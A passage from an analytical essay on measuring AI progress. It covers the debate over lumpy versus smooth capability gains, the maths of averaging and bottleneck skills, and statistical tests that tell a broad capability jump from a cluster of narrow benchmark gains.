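| Training data for one skill | Test close relatives of the skill that the data would not cover | The gain shrinks sharply, and other developers' models stay on trend | Anyone with access to the models |
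| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Compare tasks of similar difficulty with and without automatic grading | Gains cluster where a program can grade the answer, even under the old test conditions | Anyone who can pay expert graders |
| Leaked questions | Write new questions of the same kind and difficulty | The score falls back toward the trend | Anyone with access to the model |
| Practice on the test task | Fine-tune old and new models on the same practice data | The new model's lead shrinks or disappears | Anyone who can fine-tune both models |
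| More tools, attempts or thinking time | Run the previous model under the new conditions | The previous model gains nearly as much | Anyone with access to both models |
| All-or-nothing scoring | Rescore the same answers with partial credit | The leap becomes a gradual rise | Anyone with the full outputs |
| A lucky training run | Repeat the training with other seeds | Some runs leap and others fail | The developer, or outsiders using small models |
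| A skill learned suddenly | Test copies saved during training | The score leaps while the overall loss falls smoothly | The developer |

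## Whether narrow jumps average out or spread

A new release may bring sudden gains in a few of a model's many abilities. If different abilities improve suddenly at different times, general capability, which combines them all, could still rise smoothly. But some advances may raise most abilities at once, or remove an obstacle that held many of them back. Researchers were arguing about this in 2008, long before they had enough benchmarks to check.

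### The argument over lumpy progress

The economist Robin Hanson frames the question as one of "lumpiness". Progress is lumpy if it comes mainly from a few big improvements instead of a steady series of small ones (AI Impacts, *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*). In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he cites a large literature showing that usually "most of the value in innovation is found in many small innovations". He thinks computer science and AI have followed this pattern so far, and treats nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions.

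Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. The DeepMind program used nothing people had learned about Go and still improved on earlier results. Hanson replied that one big gain should hardly change anyone's view of AI progress, just as one big earthquake should hardly change estimates of how earthquake sizes are distributed. Two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence. The reply is reasonable, largely because people singled out AlphaGo Zero for the size of its gain, and nobody can select the next gain that way.

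Hanson also proposed a test based on citation counts. When papers' counts are divided by the average for their discipline and year, they nearly always follow the same roughly lognormal curve, meaning that the logarithms of the counts roughly follow a bell curve. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations, and Hanson expected that they would not. The test is weak either way because, according to the article Hanson quotes, papers attract citations partly because they already have many. This could produce the same curve in every field, whatever the real sizes of the advances.

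Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended smooth progress on other grounds in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He wrote that "we will probably have a slightly worse AI" before an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI would be valuable enough for someone to build it first. He argued that developers work directly on usefulness, so "progress in usefulness is much more likely to be linear", while features that nobody is optimizing can change much faster. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

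Christiano's argument applies even to a single advance that improved everything, because that advance would first appear in a weak form and then get stronger. It depends on whether each advance has useful early versions, whereas Hanson's depends on how many advances there are.

Christiano argued that the trend in Go broke because a large laboratory entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the records, and that the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. Such jumps should be rarer where many companies already spend heavily and have found the easy improvements. He added that an increase in research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year would bring the two views closer.

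Yudkowsky replied that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the ability of a system with all 20. A nuclear chain reaction is an extreme example. If each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. A reader commented similarly under Hanson's post that many small improvements went into the first atomic bomb, which individually added nothing to the explosive yield but together raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Small innovations can therefore combine to produce a large jump if each is worth little without the others.

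Yudkowsky's main example of a broad advance is human evolution. Relatively few genetic changes separate people from chimpanzees, yet people can do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, none of which their ancestors needed. Yudkowsky concludes that "There are in fact ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once." Christiano's explanation is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for this kind of usefulness, whereas AI developers are selecting their systems for it. Yudkowsky objects that this is a reason why AI might develop differently but doesn't show that it will. The objection is fair, but a single case from biology also can't show how often such advances occur.

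In their 2021 exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky did not settle on a bet that would separate their views. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view ruled out little in advance, and Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be. Christiano suggested that the hard part might be "aggregating across tasks into a measure you actually care about".

### When averaging works

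A short calculation shows what Hanson's argument needs. Suppose a year's progress is the total of m separate advances, whose sizes are independent and have an average of g and a standard deviation of s. The averages add up to mg. The variances also add, so the total has a standard deviation of s√m. As a share of the year's average progress, the scatter is

s√m / (mg) = (s/g) / √m

If s equals g, the scatter is 10 percent in a year with 100 advances and 1 percent in a year with 10,000. The same rule applies to averages across abilities, as in the example of the ten invented metrics. With 100 abilities, a 30-point leap in one raises the average by 0.3 points. The quantization model described earlier explains the smooth fall in a network's total loss in a similar way.

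How smooth the total is also depends on s/g, which may be large. If the sizes of advances follow a lognormal distribution like the one for citations, the relative scatter is √(e^(w²) − 1) / √m, where w is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of their size.

| w | Share of progress from the largest 1 percent of advances | Scatter with 100 advances a year | Scatter with 10,000 advances a year |
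|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 37% | 73% | 7% |

In the last row, the other 99 percent of advances still account for most of the progress. But with 100 advances a year, the standard deviation of the yearly total is 73 percent of its average. Progress could therefore be far from smooth even if Hanson is right about where most of the value comes from.

Averaging works even less well if sizes follow a power law, where the chance that an advance is larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−a). When a is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite, and the relative scatter in the total of m advances shrinks as m^(−(1 − 1/a)) instead of m^(−1/2). Having 100 times as many advances then cuts the scatter only 4.6-fold if a = 1.5 and 1.5-fold if a = 1.1, instead of the usual tenfold. At a = 1 or below, averaging does not smooth the total at all. With a = 0.5,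 the total averages only about twice the largest single advance, however many there are, so general capability jumps whenever a new largest advance arrives. Estimating a for AI would take a long record of advances measured on one scale, because a short record is likely to miss the rare, very large advances that matter most.

Averaging also fails to smooth out jumps that share a cause. In the common-shock model, the scatter of the average never falls below √ρ times the scatter of one ability, where ρ is the correlation between abilities. The arrival of reasoning models is a plausible recent example. Epoch AI found that separate trends for reasoning models and other models best fit its three accelerating metrics. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But all three metrics lean towards mathematics and programming, so the common cause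 may not have affected many other abilities.

In *Straight lines on graphs*, the blogger joelbkr believes that writing quality, research taste and similar abilities are improving about as fast as other abilities, but from lower levels. If so, a common factor probably sets the long-run pace for all of them. But joelbkr doubts that reinforcement learning caused the apparent speed-up in METR's time horizons around 2024, and suspects instead that the test tasks have become more like the training tasks.

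An advance can be large without being broad, and Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, treats the two properties separately. Hanson says that very large, or lumpy, advances are rare, and so are technologies that broadly improve abilities. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the two properties seem strongly correlated, since an AI able to improve itself would probably have both. A strong correlation would make advances with both properties much more common. Suppose one advance in 100 is very large and one in 100 is very broad. One in 10,000 would be both if the properties were independent, but one in 200 would be both if half of the very broad advances were also very large.

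### How one weak skill holds back many tasks

These calculations add up separate gains. Many tasks need several skills to work together, and then the chances of success multiply. If a task needs ten skills, and failures in each are independent, the chance of completing it is

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀

where each p is the reliability of one skill. Suppose nine skills are 95 percent reliable and the tenth is only 30 percent reliable.

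| Reliability of the nine strong skills | Reliability of the weak skill | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 19% |
| 99% | 30% | 27% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |

Raising the weak skill from 30 to 95 percent makes the task about 3.2 times as likely to succeed, and does the same for every other task that needs that skill. Perfecting the other nine skills raises the task's success rate only to 30 percent, because the weak skill is a bottleneck.

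How far the jump spreads depends on how many tasks need the skill. Suppose every task in a benchmark needs ten skills, and the model is 95 percent reliable at every skill except this one. If a fifth of the tasks need the weak skill, raising it to 95 percent lifts the overall score from 52 to 60 percent. If four-fifths need it, the same improvement lifts the score from 27 to 60 percent.

Long projects have the same structure. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, calls a 50 percent success rate on a six-hour task essentially useless, because success falls sharply when a project chains three such tasks. The chance of completing all three is 12.5 percent. At 80 percent per task it would be 51 percent, so multiplying the success rate on single tasks by 1.6 multiplies the success rate on the chain by about four. This calculation is too pessimistic if a model can notice a failure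 and try again.

Economists have studied a similar effect in whole economies. Jones and Tonetti model growth with "weak links", meaning that doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. Even when rapidly improving machines perform most tasks, the tasks that people still do limit total output. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* also suggests that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". For example, suppose output is the harmonic mean of productivity in ten tasks, all starting at 1. If nine become 100 times as productive, output rises to 9.2. Another hundredfold gain in those nine raises it only to about 10. Doubling productivity in the tenth task would then nearly double output.

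Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, applies the historian Thomas Hughes's idea of a "reverse salient" to AI's uneven abilities. Hughes used the term for a single technical or social problem that holds back a whole system. Mollick argues that when such a bottleneck is removed, everything it held back quickly follows. His example is Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro. Language models could already summarize sources and plan a presentation, but they had to build the slides by writing computer code, and the results looked dull. Once the image generator could produce legible text and accurate pictures, Google's NotebookLM could draw each slide as a single image, in almost any style. Better images also removed an obstacle to other visual documents.

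In the example, a narrow improvement spread to several uses, but all of them were visual, and users still could not edit the slides. Mollick also describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews, detailed syntheses of medical studies, in two days. The researchers estimated that the same work would take people about twelve work-years. The model could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1 percent of the errors, but a person still had to handle them.

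When people fill such gaps, removing a bottleneck may change less than the multiplication implies. If a person already performs the weak step with 95 percent reliability, the person and the model together succeed 60 percent of the time, and automating that step at the same reliability leaves the success rate unchanged. Christiano argued similarly in *Takeoff speeds* that just before automation is complete, people will be "modestly improving output rather than acting as a sharp bottleneck". Yudkowsky countered that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how Go programs stopped needing people. Automation can also make a job much faster without raising its success rate. If nine steps take a model a minute each and a person needs an hour for the tenth, automating the tenth to take a minute cuts the job from 69 minutes to 10.

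According to Mollick, Tomas Pueyo expects AI ability to grow faster than its unevenness. People's abilities are mostly fixed, so a model's worst skill could eventually exceed the best human's. In the ten-skill example, success reaches 90 percent when every skill is 99 percent reliable, and differences between skills then matter little. Mollick disagrees, arguing that some weaknesses may persist. Memory had improved very little while other abilities were rising quickly, and recruiting patients for a clinical trial would still take time however intelligent models became.

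### Evidence for a rising tide

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for gradual, broad progress. The paper distinguishes a "crashing wave", in which models quickly go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, from a "rising tide", in which they improve gradually on most tasks together. Workers with relevant job experience gave more than 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 models to 12,078 examples of text-based work. The examples were drawn from 6,648 tasks in a US government classification. An answer succeeded if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits.

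Longer tasks were only slightly harder. Making a task ten times as long lowered a 60 percent success rate to about 53 percent. When Mertens and colleagues analyzed METR's original time-horizon data in the same way, they found a slope four times as steep, which would lower 60 percent to 34 percent. The same improvement in a model therefore spreads differently along the two curves of success rate against task length. In this illustration, both curves start at 50 percent for one-hour tasks, and a new model raises the log-odds of success by 1 on every task.

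| Task length | Gain on the flatter curve | Gain on the steeper curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 62% to 81% | 87% to 95% |
| 1 hour | 50% to 73% | 50% to 73% |
| 100 hours | 37% to 61% | 10% to 24% |

Success rises by about 20 to 25 percentage points at every task length on the flatter curve, while on the steeper curve most of the gain is on medium-length tasks.

Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope of METR's curve. Errors in workers' estimates of task length could flatten the curve for office tasks, but to explain the whole difference, the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5. The researchers think the kind of work is a more likely explanation, since METR's programming and research tasks usually have definite right answers, while office work is more open-ended. Multiplying the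 success rates of a task's stages fits the office results badly. If a ten-hour task consisted of ten one-hour stages that all had to succeed, and each had a 60 percent chance, the whole task would succeed only 0.6 percent of the time.

The gains over time were also broad. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60 percent to more than 70 percent. Leading models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in nearly all job families. Larger models, by contrast, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

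These results are evidence against the idea that progress on office work comes mostly from models suddenly becoming able to do narrow groups of tasks. They are weaker evidence about single releases, because the comparisons combine many models over long periods and each job family contains many tasks, so independent narrow jumps would largely have averaged out. The survey also removed many bottlenecks by design. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, answers were limited to 700 words, and models did not have to open files, use software or consult anyone. A model that became better at gathering information, writing long documents or using software would therefore hardly have scored higher.

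### Narrow causes and broad effects

A jump can be broad in its cause or in its effects, and one doesn't imply the other. Better image generation was a fairly narrow change that improved many kinds of document. In the ten-skill example, raising nine skills from 95 to 99 percent is a broad change, but a task held back by the tenth skill improves by only 8 points. Anyone who calls a jump general should say whether most underlying abilities improved or one improvement made many tasks possible. The second kind of jump can matter just as much to users, but it is no reason to expect gains on tasks that don't need the improved skill.

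So far, a broad jump has meant one with a cause that raises most abilities together. Hanson's averaging argument and Christiano's argument about early versions can both fail even without such a cause, so the evidence relevant to the dispute includes more than the number of rising scores.

| What to observe | Result that favors smooth progress | Result that favors jumps that spread |
|---|---|---|
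| Scatter of a combined measure as testers add unrelated abilities | It keeps shrinking roughly with the square root of their number | It levels off well above zero |
| Largest advance in several years of progress | It supplies a small share of the total | It supplies much of the total |
| Systems built shortly before a large gain | They already had much of the benefit | They had most of the components but little of the benefit |
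| Other tasks after one weak skill improves | They stay on trend | Those that need the skill improve together, including ones nobody targeted |
| The next few large gains | They are isolated and affect different abilities | Several follow closely and affect many of the same abilities |

The third comparison is hard to make from outside a company because developers do not release every intermediate model. A steady series of internal improvements can reach the public as one large step. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly but "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

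## Tests that separate a broad jump from a cluster of narrow ones

When a new model scores above trend on many metrics, the cause may be a small gain everywhere or large gains in a few places. Five tests help tell these apart. An analyst can run the first four as soon as the scores come out, but the fifth depends on later releases.

Two invented cases show how well the tests work. Both have 300 metrics, and we measure each residual in units of that metric's usual scatter. Any two residuals have a correlation of 0.2, as in the common-shock model described earlier. In case A, a new model gains 0.5 standard deviations on every metric. In case B, it gains 3 standard deviations on 15 metrics and nothing on the other 285. For every test except the last, we assume the analyst knows the true trends exactly.

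### Counting the metrics above trend

Economists use a diffusion index to measure how widespread a change is. *Diffusion indexes of state and metropolitan area employment changes* (Lepoutre, 2022) explains how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates one. Each state or industry scores 100 if its employment rose, 50 if it stayed the same and 0 if it fell, and the index is the average of these scores. In June 2021, employment rose in 43 of the 51 areas (the states and the District of Columbia), fell in 6 and did not change in 2, so the index was 86.3.

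The index can differ between two gains of the same size. US private employment grew by 687,000 jobs both between May and August 2016 and between October 2019 and January 2020. The index across industries was 62.7 for the earlier period and 58.0 for the later one, so fewer industries accounted for the later gain.

For AI, the analyst can count a metric as 100 if the new model is above trend, 50 if it is very close to trend and 0 if it is below. On the ten invented metrics at the start, the model with several narrow jumps scores 60 and the model with a broad jump scores 100, although both average 8 points above trend. The Conference Board's *How to Compute Diffusion Indexes* treats any change of less than 0.05 percent as no change. For AI, a benchmark's sampling error would be a sensible threshold for "very close".

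A diffusion index measures "how many" metrics are above trend but not by "how much" (Pinto 2025, *Understanding Diffusion Indexes*). Case B raises the index only from 50 to 52.5, because half of the 15 improved metrics would have been above trend anyway. An index of 50 can mean that every metric is on trend, or that half are far above trend and half far below. Pinto recommends publishing a measure of disagreement and a confidence interval alongside the index.

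The interval is especially important when metrics are correlated. Case A raises the index to 69 on average. If the metrics were independent, the index would normally stay within about 3 points of 50, so 69 would be conclusive. With a correlation of 0.2, the index has a standard deviation of 18 points, and a common shock of +1, which one release in six exceeds, also puts 69 percent of metrics above trend. Ten out of ten metrics would land above trend by chance once in 1,024 releases if they were independent, but about once in 55 at this correlation. Epoch AI found that three of its four metrics had accelerated, a breadth count of 75 percent, but all three draw heavily on mathematics and programming.

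The result also depends on what the analyst counts. The 2016 job gain was the more widespread of the two by industry but the less widespread by state, with a state index of 86.3 against 90.2. A table with forty coding benchmarks and two legal ones has the same problem, so counting each ability once is better than counting each benchmark.

### How economists date recessions

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a non-profit organization whose dates for US recessions are the standard, uses breadth as one of three criteria for a recession. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. NBER calls these criteria depth, diffusion and duration. For a jump in AI capability, depth corresponds to the average size of the residuals, diffusion to the share of abilities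 above trend, and duration to whether later models stay above the old trend.

Each criterion has to hold to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weaker result on another. The committee called the downturn after February 2020 a recession, even though it lasted only two months, because it was so deep and widespread. Similarly, an enormous rise on nearly every metric could count as a general jump before anyone had seen the next model.

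The committee looks at several monthly measures, including employment, real income and industrial production, and gives them no fixed weights. It rejects the popular rule that a recession is two consecutive quarters of falling output, partly because a very small decline could meet that definition. The 2001 recession did not meet it. This kind of judgment handles unusual cases well, but it also lets an analyst choose whichever measures support a conclusion, unless the analyst has fixed them beforehand.

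### The average and the largest residual

An average combines small gains across all metrics, while the largest residual shows a big gain on one. If the 300 metrics were independent, their average would have a standard error of 1/√300, or 0.058. The average gain of 0.5 in case A would then be 8.7 standard errors, and the gain of 0.15 in case B would be 2.6. If each pair of metrics has a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises to 0.45, and the gains are 1.1 standard errors in case A and 0.3 in case B.

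The cutoff for the largest residual is the Bonferroni limit of 3.6 standard deviations. The table shows how often each test would detect the jump at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Test | Case A, independent | Case A, correlation 0.2 | Case B, independent | Case B, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 300 | Over 99% | 30% | 83% | 9% |
| Largest residual | 26% | 18% | 99% | 93% |

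Correlation ruins the average because a common shock looks just like a broad jump, but it does much less harm to the largest residual.

### Higher criticism

An analyst who does not know whether to expect a small rise everywhere or a large rise in a few places can use a test that can detect either. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops one from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5 percent level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

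Tukey's remedy was to test the number of significant results. For N tests at significance level α,

HC(α) = √N × (share significant at α − α) / √[ α(1 − α) ]

Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more is evidence that the results as a whole are not due to chance. The psychologist's score is −0.4. Donoho and Jin calculate the score at every level up to some limit and take the highest score, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a level.

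If the metrics are independent, the two cases stand out at different thresholds. In case B, about 14 metrics pass the 1 percent threshold, compared with 3 expected by chance, for a score of 6.4. Case B is barely visible at the 25 percent threshold, but case A is clearest there, with 129 metrics passing instead of the expected 75, for a score of 7.2.

Donoho and Jin also worked out when higher criticism beats the largest residual. Suppose N^(1−β) of the N tests have a real effect of √(2r ln N) standard deviations, where β is between 1/2 and 1. For β up to 3/4 and very large N, higher criticism succeeds if r is above β − 1/2, whereas the largest residual succeeds only if r is above (1 − √(1 − β))². When effects are rarer, with β above 3/4, this second limit applies to both methods. It also applies to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for all β in the range, if the procedure is used only to detect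 whether anything has changed.

Higher criticism has a modest advantage over the largest residual. With a million tests and about 250 real effects, the smallest detectable effect under the formulas is 1.7 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.9 for the largest residual. Donoho and Jin used a million tests in their simulation and warn that the number of tests needed near the detection limit can become enormous. With 300 metrics, the main benefit of higher criticism is that one test covers both cases.

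That benefit depends on the metrics being independent. If they have a correlation of 0.2, a common shock of +1 puts 27 of them past the 5 percent threshold even when there is no jump, for a score of 3.2. Case B, with independent metrics, scores 3.4 at the same threshold.

*Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (Hall and Jin, 2009) confirms that the standard method performs poorly on correlated data, but shows that independent noise is the hardest case for a method that uses the correlations. For example, if the noise were identical everywhere, an analyst could subtract it. In case B, subtracting the average of all 300 residuals removes nearly all of the common shock. The 15 improved metrics then stand about 3.4 standard deviations above the rest instead of 3, because the remaining scatter is smaller. In case A, the same subtraction removes the entire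 jump.

### Looking for a shared date of change

So far, the tests use only the newest model's residuals. Change-point methods search a whole history for a date at which many series shifted together. Enikeeva and Harchaoui (2013), in *High-dimensional change-point detection with sparse alternatives*, start by comparing each series before and after every possible date. For T releases and a candidate date after release s,

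Z(s) = √[ s(T − s)/T ] × (average before − average after)

They then combine the Z values of the N series in two ways. A "linear" statistic adds up all the squares:

(ΣZᵢ² − N) / √(2N)

A "scan" statistic finds the group of series with the strongest evidence of change. The best group of any given size consists of the series with the largest squares, so sorting them avoids having to try every group. The scan uses stricter thresholds to allow for the number of possible groups. The linear statistic works better than the scan when more than about √N series change, and worse when fewer do. The combined test reports a change if either statistic passes its threshold. For 300 metrics, √N is about 17, so case B falls just within the range where the scan works better.

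Squaring discards the direction of each change, which makes the test less sensitive when every metric moves the same way. With a long record and one new release, Z is essentially the residual with its sign reversed. If the metrics are also independent, the linear statistic is 3.1 for case A and 5.5 for case B, while the plain average scores 8.7 for case A. At a correlation of 0.2, the linear statistic falls to about 0.9 times its normal variation for case A and 1.5 times for case B.

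Wang and Samworth (2016), in *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection*, combine the series into one weighted average before looking for a change. The best weights are proportional to how much each series shifted. Their method estimates these weights, favouring solutions in which most are zero. The weights could help judge breadth, since similar weights on all metrics would indicate a broad change and a few large ones a narrow change. But their illustration has 1,000 series at 2,000 time points, and nine releases are hardly enough to estimate 300 weights. They also designed the method for complete historical records, not for raising an alarm as soon as possible.

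A break is easier to date in a short record if all the series change at the same time. Bai (2010), in *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data*, tries every date and chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals across all series. In simulations with ten periods, the method often missed the date with only one series but found it every time with 100. With many series, it remained precise even when the break came just before the final period. The method therefore seems well suited to a new AI model, which supplies only one observation after the possible jump.

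Bai's result assumes that a break happened and that the errors in different series are independent or only weakly correlated. The method estimates only when the break happened, so it will return a date even for a record with no break. Kim (2011), in *Estimating a common deterministic time trend break in large panels*, shows that if shared factors affect the series in proportions that correlate with the sizes of their breaks, adding more series no longer makes the estimated date converge faster. Case A is an example, because the common shock and the jump both raise every metric equally.

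Westerlund, in *Common Breaks in Means for Cross-Correlated Fixed-T Panel Data*, proposes removing the shared factors before applying an existing break-date method. That helps if the breaks differ from the usual pattern of shared movement. In case A the jump follows that pattern, so removing the shared factor would remove the jump too. *Simultaneous multiple change-point and factor analysis for high-dimensional time series* (2016) instead separates each series into a common component and a component specific to that series, then searches both for breaks. This closely matches the distinction between broad and narrow changes, but the method looks for changes in variances and correlations, so it would not directly detect a rise in level.

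### Contrasts between domains

Subtracting one group's average residual from another's cancels whatever affects both groups equally. For a group of 15 metrics and the other 285, the standard error of this contrast is

√[ (1 − 0.2) × (1/15 + 1/285) ] = 0.237

In case B, the contrast is 3, or about 13 standard errors, whereas the same jump was only 0.3 in the average of all 300 metrics. In case A, the contrast is zero because both groups gained equally. A large contrast is therefore strong evidence of a narrow jump, but a small one is consistent with either a broad jump or no jump.

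The analyst must choose the groups before seeing the residuals. Otherwise, comparing the 15 highest residuals with the rest would give a contrast of about 8 standard errors on average, even if nothing had changed. With 20 domains of 15 metrics defined in advance, the Bonferroni cutoff is only 2.8 standard errors. But fixed domains can miss a cluster that cuts across them. If the 15 improved metrics were in 15 different domains, each domain's contrast would average less than one standard error, and the largest residual would be a better test.

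Some shocks also affect only one domain. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These correlations are between scores, not residuals from a trend, but they suggest that metrics within a domain share additional variation. If residuals had a correlation of 0.4 within domains and 0.2 between them, the contrast in case B would fall from 13 standard errors to 6. A longer output limit that helps mathematics more than writing would similarly widen the normal variation.

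METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides real contrasts by estimating models' time horizons, the length of task they could complete half the time, on nine existing benchmarks. Most developers publish only an overall percentage. Where that was all METR had, it assumed the same relationship between task length and success as in its own software suite, then solved for the time horizon. When METR tried this shortcut on its own suite, the results were usually within 25 percent of the original estimates.

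In early 2025 the leading models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, with doubling times of two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer or website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, so these abilities were about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. On questions about videos, the length of the video hardly affected difficulty, and METR concluded that a time horizon might not be an appropriate measure.

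These differences are why contrasts should use residuals from each trend, not raw gains. METR's estimated trend for one mathematics contest doubles the horizon every three months, so the horizon would quadruple in six months. The self-driving trend would raise its horizon by 23 percent in the same period. Comparing raw gains would suggest a narrow jump in mathematics even if both were exactly on trend. Residuals can be compared even when the horizons differ greatly in length, because a computer-use horizon of one minute can be above its own trend while a programming horizon of 100 minutes is below its own.

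METR's comparison is also evidence about breadth. Horizons in science and mathematics were growing about as quickly as those in its software tasks, so the fast growth was not limited to software. But most of these benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and METR notes that the main skills in management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the US, are mostly missing. METR adds that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in areas that are about to progress. If the gains in a set of domains have the same cause, the contrasts between them will be small, whatever has happened in other domains.

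Some apparent differences between trends come from the data used. METR estimated growth on the mathematics contest from results on individual questions and again from published overall scores. The overall scores gave a steeper trend, probably because they were missing for models from early 2024. The trends also depend on how long the tasks take people, which METR often had to estimate.

Past scores can help the analyst choose which domains to compare. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one large component accounts for most of the variation between models. A much smaller second component, of borderline significance, separates models that are good at agentic tasks from those good at vision and mathematics. It is jokingly called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models tend towards the agentic side. If a new Claude model does better on agentic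 tasks than on mathematics, the analyst should compare that gap with the one for earlier Claude models before calling it a narrow jump.

### Metrics that nobody targeted

A broad jump should also raise abilities that the developer was not trying to improve. To check this, the analyst needs tests that the developer had little reason or opportunity to train for, such as new or private benchmarks.

Epoch AI launched two benchmarks in mid-2026. Mantell and Stewart describe EBR-bench, which tests whether models learn from their mistakes when they repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR, lets models write code on their own for weeks at a time. Coding is a major target for developers, so MirrorCode tests how far that ability extends. Learning from repeated play is further from what most benchmarks reward, so a rise in EBR-bench scores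 would be better evidence of a broad jump.

A new test has no past scores and so no trend. The analyst can create a trend by running older models on the test, plotting their scores by release date, and fitting a line as for any other metric. This takes more work than looking up published scores, but every model gets the same questions, tools and limits, so a change in test conditions can't cause the jump. The analyst can't do this once developers withdraw the older models.

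The next step is to compare targeted and untargeted metrics. Suppose the developer had trained for 280 of the 300 metrics and raised each by 0.5 standard deviations, while the other 20 stayed on trend. The average of all 300 would look almost the same as in case A, but the two groups would differ by 2.4 standard errors. That is reasonable evidence that the gain came from a wide training effort and did not spread beyond it.

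If the gain reaches the 20 untargeted metrics, they are nearly as informative about a general shift as all 300. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.49, compared with 0.45 for the full set. An analyst with limited time is therefore better off finding 20 varied, untargeted tests before collecting hundreds of standard ones.

A flat result can mislead if the test is too hard. In July 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported little evidence on EBR-bench that models learned from experience. Even if the next model also showed little sign of learning, it might have improved in ways too small for the test to detect. A sudden rise can mislead too, since new benchmarks tend to cover tasks that models are just starting to manage.

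It is also hard to know what a developer targeted in training, and a public benchmark may become a target soon after it appears. Private questions stay useful longer, but testers who use a model through the developer's service send the questions to the developer's computers. Outsiders also can't check the quality of questions they haven't seen.

### Later models and other developers

If an unusual common shock caused a cluster of high scores, the next release's scores should fall back towards the old trend. After a real jump, later models should stay above the old trend by about the same amount, and after an acceleration the gap should grow.

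Waiting to confirm a jump could delay the announcement until several newer models are out. Since 1978, the NBER's committee has announced the start or end of a recession between 4 and 21 months after it happened, with an average delay of 7 months for starts and 15 for ends. The committee waits until it has no doubt and the statistical agencies have revised their data, and it has never had to change a date it announced. An AI developer that releases a model every three months could release seven in 21 months.

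Later releases settle the matter quickly only if the analyst is sure of the old trend. So far, we have assumed that the trends are known exactly, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them. The table shows how this affects case A. The last column is based on eight earlier releases and a fitted line with a step at the new model.

| Releases since the jump, including the new model | Standard errors if the trend is known | Standard errors if the trend is estimated |
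|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

When the trend is estimated, two more years of releases add almost nothing, because a slightly steeper line with no step would fit the scores nearly as well, even with the later releases included. A longer history helps more. With 20 earlier releases instead of eight, case A would reach 1.5 standard errors after four releases. Even that figure may be too high, since successive models from one developer often share an original training run.

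An analyst can get more observations without waiting by including other developers. If four developers made the same jump at about the same time, their shocks were independent, and their trends were known, case A would rise from 1.1 standard errors to 2.2. The analyst should fit a separate trend for each developer, since a newcomer may be catching up. Epoch AI publishes scores by developer and release date, which makes this possible for some benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 49 percent in August 2024. The company's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini scored 50 and 60 percent the next month. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 87 percent. That sequence is consistent with a new method spreading between companies, but ten months of ordinary progress could also explain much of the rise.

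Whether a jump appears at several developers is better evidence about its cause than about its breadth. If several companies start training on the same kind of programming task, a narrow jump will appear at all of them. A broad jump may stay with one company for some time if it depends on a secret method or an unusually large training run. Score changes at different companies also may not be independent, because the same outside testers often evaluate all the models and may change their methods for all of them at once.

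### How large a broad jump has to be

A narrow cluster is easier to confirm than a broad jump because the unaffected metrics in the same release serve as a comparison group. In case B, the 285 unchanged metrics show how large the common shock was. Case A has no unchanged metrics, so the analyst can only compare the new release with the few earlier ones.

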